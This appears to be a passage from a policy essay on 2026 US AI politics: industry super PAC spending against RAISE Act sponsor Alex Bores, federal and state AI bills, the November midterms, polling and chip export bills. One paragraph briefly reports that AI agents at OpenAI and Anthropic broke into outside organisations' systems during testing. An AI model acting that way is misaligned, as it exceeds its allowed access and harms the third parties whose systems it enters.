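Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, and lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35.

Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed Lasher with at least $10 million, so outside money was roughly equal on the two sides. Lasher had been Hochul's director of policy, and both she and the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, endorsed him.

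Bores was already an underdog when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Bettors on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning at the time, and 31 per cent by the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by attracting national coverage and millions of dollars in support. Nobody can tell from one race what would have happened without the money.

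Lasher's win also helped the industry less than it might have hoped. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies that had intervened in the race.

### Votes on measures, or legislators' fear

There is no good evidence that this spending changed a vote on any of the measures in the table. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Leading the Future existed. Illinois's House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026, when the super PAC was already well funded and active. About a month after Bores lost, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require yearly audits but also limit state laws, as the industry wanted.

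More plausibly, the money made some legislators wary. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, told San Francisco Public Press that the opposition to Bores was "focused solely and wholly" on his AI bill.

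Fear is hard to measure because a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. The threat may have affected New York, since the campaign against Bores became public while Hochul was negotiating over his bill. But Bores agreed to the weaker text jointly with Gounardes, who wasn't the target.

Two other sponsors of AI laws won seats in Congress with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future could not rely on the candidates it backed to oppose state AI regulation. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of such regulation.

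The money can still help industry without changing many minds. A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, so its opponents need to stop it only once. One friendly committee chair may help them more than a dozen ordinary supporters. But Culpepper concluded that managers' influence over takeover rules came from lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not from campaign donations.

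### Break-ins, a coalition letter and a change of majority

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it later described the incident in a technical report. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Until then, opponents of incident reporting could treat the danger as hypothetical.

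Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. In early 2025 the company had asked for a voluntary national framework. The incidents may have persuaded it, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer one national law to several state laws. At about the same time, its president, Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after objections from OpenAI employees, who were angry about the campaign against Bores.

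A week later, twenty organisations and five individuals, including Bores, wrote to the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts, and asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so support for binding rules extended well beyond AI safety organisations.

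The incidents probably help explain the demands made in September, but they can't explain industry's defeats earlier that year, such as the Connecticut and Illinois laws.

In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues add that the party took six governorships, for a total of 30. The election quickly affected federal bills. Representative Lori Trahan announced her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act within three weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, lawmakers and analysts thought the election and the Megaspeed affair had given the chip bills new momentum. The White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies had helped stall earlier efforts.

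With 56 senators, the new Democratic majority would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and the president could veto any bill that passed. Democrats also disagree about who should write AI laws. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

### Wanting regulation and wanting a particular clause

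In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But the second question combined AI with data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, describes anger that centred on data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. A vote against a data centre because of its electricity use doesn't show whether the voter wants an auditor to read a developer's safety records.

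A politician can satisfy a general wish for regulation while dropping the clause that companies most dislike. In California and New York, politicians got credit for a safety law while developers avoided some of the more demanding provisions.

Even organised supporters of regulation do not all ask for the same clauses. The September letter put audits among its minimum demands but did not mention a duty to report incidents, although its main argument was based on incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, did include mandatory incident reporting in its plan for the new Congress.

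Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, suggested that Congress should vote on each of the three chip bills separately. Trade groups were still warning that mandatory tracking would discourage exports and help Chinese competitors, and separate votes would have required members to accept or reject that argument openly. The bills' supporters made them more likely to pass by putting them into the defence package, but a vote for the whole package will not show how many members would have supported location checks alone.
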